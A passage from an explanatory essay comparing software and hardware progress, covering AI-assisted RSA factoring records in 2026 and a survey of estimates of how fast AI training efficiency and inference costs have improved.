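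### Old methods on new chips

Other gains in 2026 were immediately useful and involved almost no new mathematics. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Since 1991, researchers have tested their methods on a published list of such numbers.

In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit (829-bit) number, using the number field sieve, the fastest publicly known method for factoring very large numbers. According to *RSA-250 Factored*, the work was equivalent to about 2,700 years on a single processor core. Hall reports in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that team member Emmanuel Thomé estimated RSA-260 would take about three times as much computation.

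The record stood until September 3, 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 with the help of its coding agent, Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, which has 270 digits, with the help of Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how both used coding agents to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis's calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running throughout.

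The method was still the number field sieve. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, calls the records "faster engineering, not a math break". An earlier GPU version, described in *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units*, moved only one step of the sieve to the GPU and left the memory-intensive part to ordinary processors. Factoring software was not yet using speed that the newer chips offered, much as Leiserson's Python program left most of its machine idle.

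Even counting the two records set in 16 days, the record has grown more slowly since 2013 than in the two decades before. Grace found that it had grown by about 5.5 digits a year over those two decades, reaching 232 digits in 2013. At that pace it would have passed 300 digits by September 2026. It stood at 270 after both new records, so the agents made up only part of the shortfall.

AI agents have also found new methods for attacking RSA. In November 2026, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, had found more efficient ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit keys and to factor the keys themselves. The 2048-bit keys in common use remain safe. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring one with the number field sieve would be about 35 billion times harder than factoring RSA-896.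 Hardware doubling every two years would take 70 years to close that gap.

Experiments like the SAT time leap, which run new software on old hardware, would leave out Lu and Weis's work because a computer from 1999 couldn't run the GPU versions of the sieve.

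## How fast is AI software improving?

Researchers measure progress in AI software by how much less training compute a newer model needs to reach the same level of ability as an older one. They can't measure it by running the software on old machines, because nobody could train a modern AI model on a computer from 1999.

Most papers call this fall in required compute "algorithmic progress", but some of it comes from better training data, so "AI software progress" is a more accurate name. Researchers estimate it either by tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability over time or by fitting a formula to data from many models.

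### Following one level of ability

To measure progress at one level of ability, researchers find the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier one. A plot of these models' training compute against date forms a falling line, and its slope is the rate of progress.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown applied this method to AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. They rebuilt popular later models and found that by 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) reports that this means efficiency doubled every 16 months, which is growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

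Translation improved faster. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites another result from the same work. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017 and matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of almost 4 a year.

Because few models set records, a coincidence of release dates can ruin this method's estimate. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives an extreme case. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If methods improved fivefold every month, they would improve by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year. The sensible explanation is that xAI used far more compute than it needed to.

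### Fitting a formula to many models

The other method uses ordinary models as well as record holders. It starts from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the resources used to train it:

*L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β*

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. *A / N^α* is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and *B / D^β* is the extra loss from limited training text. *A* and *B* scale these two terms, and *α* and *β* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

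This formula contains no date, so it treats a model from 2013 as no worse in design than one from 2023. Ho and colleagues added the date. They assumed that better methods make a network behave as if it had more parameters and more training text, by a constant percentage each year:

*L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−u(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−v(Y − Y₀))*

*Y* is the date the model appeared and *Y₀* is a reference year. *u* and *v* are the rates at which new methods shrink the two terms when the actual size and amount of text stay the same.

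To turn these rates into savings, we have to compare them with the benefit of simply using more resources. A year of better methods helps as much as multiplying the parameters by *e^(u/α)* and the text by *e^(v/β)*. The "effective" number of parameters and the "effective" amount of text therefore double in

*T_N = (α / u) × ln 2* and *T_D = (β / v) × ln 2*

Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the two growth rates add up:

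*1 / T_C = 1 / T_N + 1 / T_D*

For example, if the effective number of parameters doubled every 24 months and the effective amount of text doubled every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231, dating from 2012 to 2023. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95 percent interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a yearly factor between 6.3 and 1.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that a related analysis of image recognition gave a halving time of 9 months, with an interval from 4 to 25 months.

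*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this approach to how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines can't explain. The approach counts any improvement that extra compute can't explain as software progress, so an error in the estimated benefit of compute causes an error in the estimated rate of software progress.

We should be cautious about extending the trend over many years. It implies that better methods produced a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They point out that such a gain would be hard to observe, since early researchers rarely trained language models with very large amounts of compute. We therefore don't know how well the methods of 2014 would have worked with the amounts of compute used in 2023.

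### Newer estimates

Tests of AI ability have become a problem for both methods, because a hard test becomes easy within a year or two and then no longer shows which good models are better than others.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 tests into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. A model and a test with equal values give a score of 50 percent. Because many models had taken several tests, the researchers could estimate all the values together, even for models that had no test in common. They then described capability as

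*C = k × ln F + b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute brings, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods were therefore worth a factor of *e^(0.297/0.168)*, or about 6, in compute each year.

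The estimates behind that central figure vary widely. The researchers had only three suitable model families, all from Meta, with four models each. They estimated a factor of 4 a year from LLaMA 2, 5 from the original LLaMA, and about 20 from LLaMA 3.1. They distrust the last figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used tasks instead of test scores. METR measures an AI model by its *time horizon*, which is how long people need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that a 1 percent increase in compute lengthens it by about 0.45 percent. On those figures, effective compute must have grown almost 14-fold a year. If actual training compute grew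 fourfold a year, better methods account for the remaining factor of about 3.4. The paper's full calculation gives 3.5.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, also follows fixed levels of ability. Scher drew a separate line for each of several levels, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted toward the lines Scher trusted most came to about 60. Scher expected a factor of around 20 for the following year.

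In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the progress that all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a factor of three to four a year.

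| Estimate | Method | Models | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with a time trend | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, November 2025 | Time horizons | 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 2–37 |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 38 tests on one scale | up to 2025 | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher, December 2025 | Least compute at fixed levels | 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 |
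| Mertens and colleagues, February 2026 | Separate effects for time and company | 2022–2025 | 3–4 | not given |
| Anson Ho, February 2026 | Judgment based on earlier estimates | recent | 10 | 2–50 |

Scher's and Anson Ho's ranges are personal 80 percent intervals, and Scher's is a forecast for the following year. The 2025 range from Ho and colleagues is instead the spread across the three LLaMA families. According to Anson Ho, recalculating the group's 2024 interval with updated data gave 1.5 to 64, so the original interval was too narrow.

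Publications from later in 2026 mostly repeat these figures. In August, *The Closing Window* cited existing estimates of 3 to 60 times a year, and in October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still used the 8.4-month halving time. The measurements therefore leave out models released in 2026, even though capabilities have risen quickly since they were taken.

### When some labs have better methods

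The 2024 formula assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly wrong. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that these differences can bias the result in either direction. Suppose the labs with the most training text also have the best methods. Their models do well for both reasons, but the formula includes only the text, so it overstates how much extra text helps. Each year's improvement then seems equivalent to a smaller increase in text than it really is, and the estimate of software progress is too low.

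The estimate comes out too high if labs with better methods use less text. This could easily happen, because a lab that can already build the best product with a modest amount of text has little reason to pay for more.

Whitfill found a hint that the second error had occurred. Experiments that kept the methods fixed put β, the exponent for training text, at around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. If a year of better methods cuts the data term by 5 percent, the same cut would otherwise take 3.6 times as much text when β is 0.04, but only 1.15 times as much when it is 0.37. The estimated growth rate could therefore be about nine times too high. If the whole estimate were off by that much, the compute needed for a given loss would take more than six years to halve instead of 8.4 months, and software would be improving by only 12 percent a year, much more slowly than AI chips.

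Whitfill calls this a first rough estimate, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues, for example, attributed the gap to the size of the models in their data. Whitfill also simulated the problem using the actual dates and amounts of text from their study, setting the true rate of progress in using data at 45 percent a year. When labs with more text tended to have better methods (a correlation of 0.5), the formula gave 16.5 percent. With the opposite correlation, it gave 93 percent. These figures depend on how much the labs' methods differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

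Anson Ho, the joint first author of the 2024 paper, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". It is a good reason not to rely on that paper alone. But an error as large as ninefold now looks unlikely, because newer studies avoid much of the problem and still find rapid progress. Two of them, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and a 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, estimated the benefit of compute within families of models that shared the same methods, so differences between labs couldn't distort that part of the calculation. They found progress of 3.5 and 6 times a year, respectively. Mertens and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between major developers and found three to four times a year.

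This evidence is not conclusive. Whitfill and colleagues studied only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and warned that other models might behave differently. Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same company. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile, even after they adjusted for company and date. Some bias also remains if companies decide how much compute to spend on a model partly by how well its methods work in small trials. Assigning methods and compute at random would remove that bias, but it would be extremely expensive for the largest models.

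### Catching up and moving ahead

Much of the disagreement in the table arises because researchers asked two different questions. Scher asked how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. Others asked how much new methods improve the best models. The answers can differ, just as the gain from new chess methods depended on the level of play.

Catching up should be faster, partly because of *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Anson Ho notes that an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the ability of the language model BERT with only 3 percent of the training compute. Most estimates count only the final training run, so they leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to copy an existing ability, but it doesn't necessarily help anyone build a better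 model than the original.

Leaving out distilled models doesn't always lower the estimate. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues estimated about a sixfold improvement per year without them and about fivefold with them. However, companies often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, so the researchers couldn't be sure they had found all the distilled ones.

Mertens and colleagues found that the two kinds of progress can differ greatly. Among major developers, the least training compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in a little over two years, or about 6-fold a year. When they included small developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold, which is on the order of 50-fold a year and close to Scher's higher figure. The best models improved mainly by using more compute. Their compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, and the increase accounted for 80 to 90 percent of their performance.

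That 5,000-fold rise probably exaggerates the role of compute. The comparison starts with Llama 70B, the best model in the data up to September 2023, although OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 that March. Starting from GPT-4 would have given a smaller increase in both compute and performance.

Training for specific benchmarks can also inflate estimates of software progress that rely on test scores. Developers can prepare a model for the kinds of questions that appear on well-known tests, which raises its scores more than its usefulness in other work. Anson Ho thinks the effect is fairly small because models also improve on tasks their developers didn't prepare them for, but doesn't know how to measure it.

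*Post-training* is even harder to account for. After a model has learned to predict text, a stage called pre-training, developers train it further to follow instructions or work through problems step by step. The 2024 formula covers only pre-training, so it leaves out these later improvements. Anson Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, improved compute efficiency roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests.

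The newer studies include some gains from post-training, but companies publish little about how much compute it takes. If a study counts the improvement but not the compute used to produce it, the newer models look more efficient than they are. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which isn't included in their training compute. Anson Ho's figure of 10 times a year is meant to account for all training compute, including post-training. It is higher than most formal estimates, and there is little evidence for the difference.

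### The price of an answer

Users pay to run a model, not to train it, and the two costs can change independently. For example, a developer may train a small model for unusually long because it will be cheap to run afterwards. A fall in price is therefore a different kind of evidence from a fall in training compute.

Companies usually quote prices per million tokens, which can be misleading because models may use different numbers of tokens to answer the same question. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, for a total of 1 cent. If a new reasoning model costs $1 per million tokens but writes 20,000 tokens to reach the same answer, the total doubles to 2 cents even though the price per token is 90 percent lower.

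In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by calculating the cost of running an entire test. For dates between April 2024 and November 2025, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time. Among the best-value models, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming.

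Software is only one reason for the fall. Chips also became cheaper to use, and competition may have forced companies to accept smaller profits. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that other companies can run them. Since any seller can offer the same model, none can charge much more than it costs to run. They then divided the remaining fall by the improvement in hardware, about 1.3 times a year. This left a factor of around 3 a year, which they attributed to better methods, broadly defined to include distillation and better data. For the science test, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the factor as 3.22, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

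The calculation assumes that sellers of open-weight models had little profit to give up. If their margins also shrank, software's true contribution was below 3. The rate also depends heavily on the level of ability. Across all models, the price of scoring in the highest range on the science test fell 31-fold a year, while the price of scoring in the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published a higher estimate of the total fall in cost. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes their finding that the cost of a given level of performance has dropped by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, across five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, the cost after a year is 0.53⁴, or about 8 percent, of what it was, a 13-fold fall. The costs of electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell that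 quickly.

The longer period may explain part of the difference from the results of Gundlach and colleagues, who suggested that prices may have fallen unusually fast in the early years of language models. An older Epoch AI analysis, based on prices per token, found prices falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. These higher figures don't account for the extra tokens that newer models use.

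Gundlach and colleagues found that, despite both results, the cost of running the leading models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and wrote much longer answers. OpenAI, for instance, spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on a test of abstract puzzles. When the researchers held spending per answer constant, scores on the science test improved only about half as fast.

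### How this compares with chips

The table converts the central estimates into doubling times. For prices and required compute, this is the time in which they halve.

| What improved | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49 | 21 months |
| Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Compute to pre-train language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 8.4 months |
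| Cost of running models, software's part, 2024–2025 | about 3 | 7.6 months |
| Compute for a given time horizon, 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 6.6 months |
| Compute for a given capability, 38 tests combined | 6 | 4.6 months |
| Anson Ho's best guess for all training | 10 | 3.6 months |
| Total cost of a given performance since 2023 | 13 | 3.2 months |

The last row reflects better software, better chips and any change in profit margins. Dividing it by the improvement in chips, 1.3 to 1.5 times a year, leaves a factor of roughly 9 to 10 for software and margins combined.

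On every central estimate, AI software has improved faster than AI chips. The gap is small for AlexNet, but the estimates for language models imply doubling times less than half as long as those for chips. Software improved more slowly only if something like Whitfill's ninefold correction or the lowest figures from one of the LLaMA families is right. That is possible, but several methods with different weaknesses would all have to be wrong in the same direction.

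Higher spending contributes more to the growth in computing than better hardware does. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines a 1.5-fold yearly gain in compute per dollar, a 2.5-fold yearly rise in spending on hardware and a 3-fold yearly gain from better algorithms. Together, these multiply effective compute about 11-fold a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms provide 45 percent of that growth, higher spending 38 percent and better hardware 17 percent. The paper also cites a 6-fold yearly estimate for algorithms, which would raise their share to 58 percent.

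However, AI is a poor guide to software in general because people tend to measure the fields that improve quickly, as Grace warned. In Sherry and Thompson's survey, the median algorithm family took almost three years to double in efficiency even on problems with a billion items.

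## Does software progress depend on hardware progress?

By 2013, computer hardware was about a million times cheaper than four decades earlier. That year, Robin Hanson observed on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that hardly anything else useful had improved nearly as fast, with the odd exception of algorithms. He quoted figures for sparse linear systems, which are large sets of equations that each involve only a few of the unknowns. Over 25 years, better hardware had sped up solving them by a factor of 10,000, and better software by a factor of a million. That is a doubling every 23 months for hardware and every 15 months for software.

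Hanson found this puzzling because chips come from huge companies that coordinate closely and rely mostly on their own research, while algorithms come from many small groups that watch and copy one another. He considered four things that might drive progress in both.

| Possible driver | How it would work | Hanson's view |
|---|---|---|
| Digital technology | Engineers can reason formally about digital designs, which speeds up their work | Many digital technologies improve much more slowly |
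| Software tools | Chip designers and algorithm designers both use better programs | Accounts of the two fields give these tools little credit |
| Algorithms | Better algorithms make each new generation of chips possible | Not the story he had heard |
| Hardware | Faster machines let researchers try out more ideas for algorithms | Roughly fits what he had heard |

Hanson preferred the hardware explanation, that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas but can't explore most of them until machines get faster. He soon added a variation, that people already know the better methods, but these have such high overheads that they are worth using only on large machines.

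Single processors had nearly stopped getting faster by 2013, while chip makers kept adding more of them. Based on his explanation, Hanson therefore expected algorithms that do many steps in parallel to keep improving, and algorithms that must work one step at a time to improve more slowly. If progress in parallel hardware later slowed too, he expected progress in the algorithms that use it to slow as well. He also concluded that governments should subsidize hardware research rather than algorithm research, since better algorithms would follow anyway, if a little later.

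Hardware and software progress could also both depend on something outside computing, such as how quickly researchers learn about each other's results or how fast the economy grows. But that should have sped up other technologies too, and few have improved nearly as fast as computers.

The coincidence looks weaker now than it did in 2013. Sherry and Thompson's survey found that some families of algorithms improved far faster than hardware and others hardly at all, although researchers in every field could buy the same computers. Hardware alone therefore can't determine how fast algorithms improve, though it could still determine how much a new algorithm is worth.

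### Taking a language model apart

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which tries to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' formula implies for language models. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

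Most components made little difference. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers to keep them in a workable range. A newer way of recording the order of the words gave a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, gave a factor of 1.17.

The gains were even smaller in combination. Based on the individual results, replacing four components at once should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't suit each other, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

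The most important comparison is with the LSTM, the leading design for language models before the transformer. At this small scale, the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers didn't test, including better data, raises the total factor to about 76. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes to see whether the gains grow with scale. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters and the largest transformer about 29 million. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had already distinguished advances that help at any scale from those that need a lot of compute in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), and suggested that the transformer was one that needs a lot of compute.

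The experiments supported them. The researchers assumed that no amount of compute could bring the loss below 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of that floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. A transformer with older components improved with scale almost as quickly as the modern one, so the small refinements since 2017 had barely changed that rate.

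They identified one other scale-dependent improvement, a better way to divide compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law which implied that developers should spend most of any increase in compute on the network. With 100 times as much compute, a developer following it would use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that both should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each in this example. Following Kaplan's law wasted little compute at the sizes his team had tested, but it wasted more and more as models grew.

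The table shows the results of extending the researchers' curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023. The shares in the last column use logarithms because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
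| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88 percent of the gain, and the total comes within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain. They estimate that algorithms may have improved just 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years, so algorithms improved more than hardware only for people who had large amounts of computing power.

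The researchers' revisions have affected these totals much more than the share of the gain credited to the two changes. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a total of 6,930 for 2023, about twice the current figure. The group's summary for a general audience, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, credited the same two changes with 91 percent of the gain at 2025 levels of compute.

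### A gain that grows without new ideas

A short calculation shows how one invention can look like years of steady progress. Call the part of a model's error that more compute can remove its reducible error. Suppose that with compute *C* this error is *A × C^(−a)* for the old method and *B × C^(−b)* for the new one, where *b* is greater than *a*. The new method matches the old one with a smaller amount of compute, *c*, when

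*B × c^(−b) = A × C^(−a)*

Solving for *c* gives *c = (B / A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)*. The compute-equivalent gain is *C* divided by *c*:

*gain = (A / B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)*

If *a* and *b* are equal, the exponent of *C* is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If *b* is larger, the gain rises with compute.

For example, if *a/b* is 0.8, the gain grows as *C* to the power 0.2. The compute used for notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the measured gain rises by 33 percent a year, since 4.1 to the power 0.2 is 1.33. After six years it is more than five times as large, even without any new ideas after the first year.

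This calculation assumes that the old method's compute grows, but in practice developers switch to the new method and give it more compute. In terms of the new method's compute, the gain grows as *c^(b/a − 1)*, which in this example is *c^0.25*, or 42 percent a year.

Gundlach and colleagues measured slopes of *a* = 0.067 for the LSTM and *b* = 0.093 for the transformer. The fitted curves cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better choice. Any useful language model needs far more compute than that, and the curves may not hold at so small a scale. But this is the pattern Hanson described in his variation, in which a method with high overheads becomes worthwhile once machines are large enough.

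### Fast and stationary at the same time

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains a series of transformers with more and more compute but never changes the method. The models use a *mixture of experts*, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The series becomes 63 percent more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so its rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

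Both measurements are correct. The first is useful for estimating how long LSTMs could have kept up, and the second for checking whether methods are still improving. A trend measured against an old baseline can continue for as long as developers keep buying more compute, even if next year's methods are no better than this year's.

This may have inflated the estimate by Ho and colleagues, whose formula assumes that methods improve with time and not with the amount of compute. Training compute rose over the same years, so the formula can attribute gains from larger models to the passage of time. A reader of a post by Steven Byrnes defended the formula, arguing that the data include models of different sizes from the same year, so the formula should in principle show no progress if newer models were no better than older ones of the same size. The reader conceded that date and compute are so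 closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy.

### How far the curves can stretch

The LSTM experiments used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 estimate depends on the curves staying straight over a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho called this extrapolation heroic, though he gives the argument for scale dependence considerable weight.

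Small errors in the slopes also produce large errors in the total at that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the slopes 25 percent smaller or larger, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain throughout that range.

The LSTM may also have had an unfair disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings might have given the LSTM a steeper slope and a smaller gap at 2023 compute. The estimate for Chinchilla depends on the assumption that developers had been following Kaplan's advice, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they were.

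Other evidence suggests that scale matters more than the experiments imply. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) points out that Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Tillman cites one study that found a 7-fold gain with 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain with 10²⁰ FLOP. Both found that the gain grows with compute.

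The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows is fairly good, because the growth appears in or near the range of the experiments. The figure of 3,360 is not a measurement and is much less certain.

### Better data

Anson Ho noted in early 2026 that AI models had improved a lot over the previous year even though their training compute had hardly grown. Scale dependence can't easily explain this, and Ho thought better training data was the more likely cause.

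Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. His main example was two open models, Qwen3 and the older Llama 2, which have nearly the same design, though Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's developers trained it on large amounts of material made for teaching mathematics, programming and factual questions. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure internet forums, which tests don't cover. Millidge offered little systematic evidence but proposed gathering some by training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

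Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran such an experiment in 2026 and described it in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published method of building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models with combinations of method and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them mostly on fairly easy multiple-choice questions. The 2019 collection consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, the text had improved to a much larger collection of pages that a trained program had picked out as the most useful.

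Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models by 3.7. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is well short of the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two factors, so multiplying separate improvements exaggerates progress here too.

These results don't contradict those of Gundlach and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Ho's 22,000-fold figure is based on how well models predict text. Choosing better training pages helps only slightly with predicting a fixed sample of ordinary text, but much more with answering exam questions. Improved data is therefore a poor explanation for Ho's figure and a better one for the rapid gains in studies that use test scores.

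Improvements in data also depend less on hardware, since a small developer can download a better collection of text without buying more chips. But the benefit may shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has room for only the best material, whereas a large one can learn from mediocre pages as well and needs far more text than a strict filter would leave. Forethought cites a paper that found it is best not to filter at all when there is enough compute. The supply of text is limited too, because most of the collections in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages.

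Gundlach thinks much of the apparent improvement in data came from using it better. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026), he points out that GPT-2's developers trained it on the same text many times, while people reproducing it today train once on a larger collection. OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently by collecting more pages of the same quality. Gundlach guesses that better quality, with the amount of text held constant, improved training efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

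### Byrnes's breakdown

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) divides progress into five parts: the core learning method, ways of handling long inputs, tuning for particular hardware, better data, and new kinds of training that add abilities rather than save compute. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has never trained a language model, counts the transformer itself as progress in the core method, followed by perhaps another tenfold improvement since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.

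His account of tuning shows that hardware progress also depends on software. Suppose a company's programs use 60 percent of its chips' theoretical speed. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40 percent. Its engineers then tune the programs and bring it back to 60. The programs now run 1.5 times as fast as before the tuning, but counting that as software progress and the full speed of the new chips as hardware progress would count the same gain twice. The gains from tuning are also limited, as they were for Leiserson's matrix program.

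Byrnes checked his estimates against nanochat, a program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost had fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years. He suggested that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, tuning 2.5 and better data 8. He chose these factors to multiply to exactly 600, so the example shows only that his estimates are possible.

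Readers disputed several of them. One pointed out that large training runs used 30 percent of their chips' theoretical speed in 2019 and between 38 and 55 percent more recently, so tuning could not have produced the 20-fold gain that the first version of Byrnes's post had allowed for. Byrnes revised that part. The same reader listed 15 newer methods that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. One of the researchers replied that their study ends in 2023, before these methods appeared.

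Another reader questioned whether data and algorithms can be separated at all. Reasoning models learn by attempting problems whose answers a program can check. These problems are data, but they were useless to developers until someone invented a way to train on them. How much each contributed depends on the other, as with the new solvers and the new computer in the SAT experiment.

### Racing toward a fixed target

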